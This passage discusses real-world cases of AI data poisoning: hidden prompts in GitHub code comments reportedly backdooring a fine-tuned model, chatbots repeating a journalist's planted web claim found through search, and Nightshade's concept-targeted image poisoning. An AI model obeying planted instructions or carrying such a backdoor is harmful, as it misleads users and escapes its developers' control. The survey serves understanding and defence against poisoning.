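Accounts of real poisoning often describe something other than class-targeted poisoning. Lakera, a security company, lists a 2025 case called Basilisk Venom, in which hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub reportedly gave a fine-tuned model a backdoor. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a web page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours, which is too fast for ordinary retraining, so they probably found the page through a web search. Vectra AI, another security company, says in *Data poisoning* that it found no figure in any analyst report or survey for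 how often poisoning happens.

Real cases of class-targeted poisoning are most likely to come from Nightshade's users, because the tool attacks particular concepts. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could apply it to pictures of Cinderella and agree with other companies on a shared target such as "mermaid". Shan's team has also discussed the tool's use with several companies in creative industries.

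The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Generators fail on some concepts even without poisoning, and outsiders can't search a private dataset for the cause. A company that found poison in its own data might not announce it.
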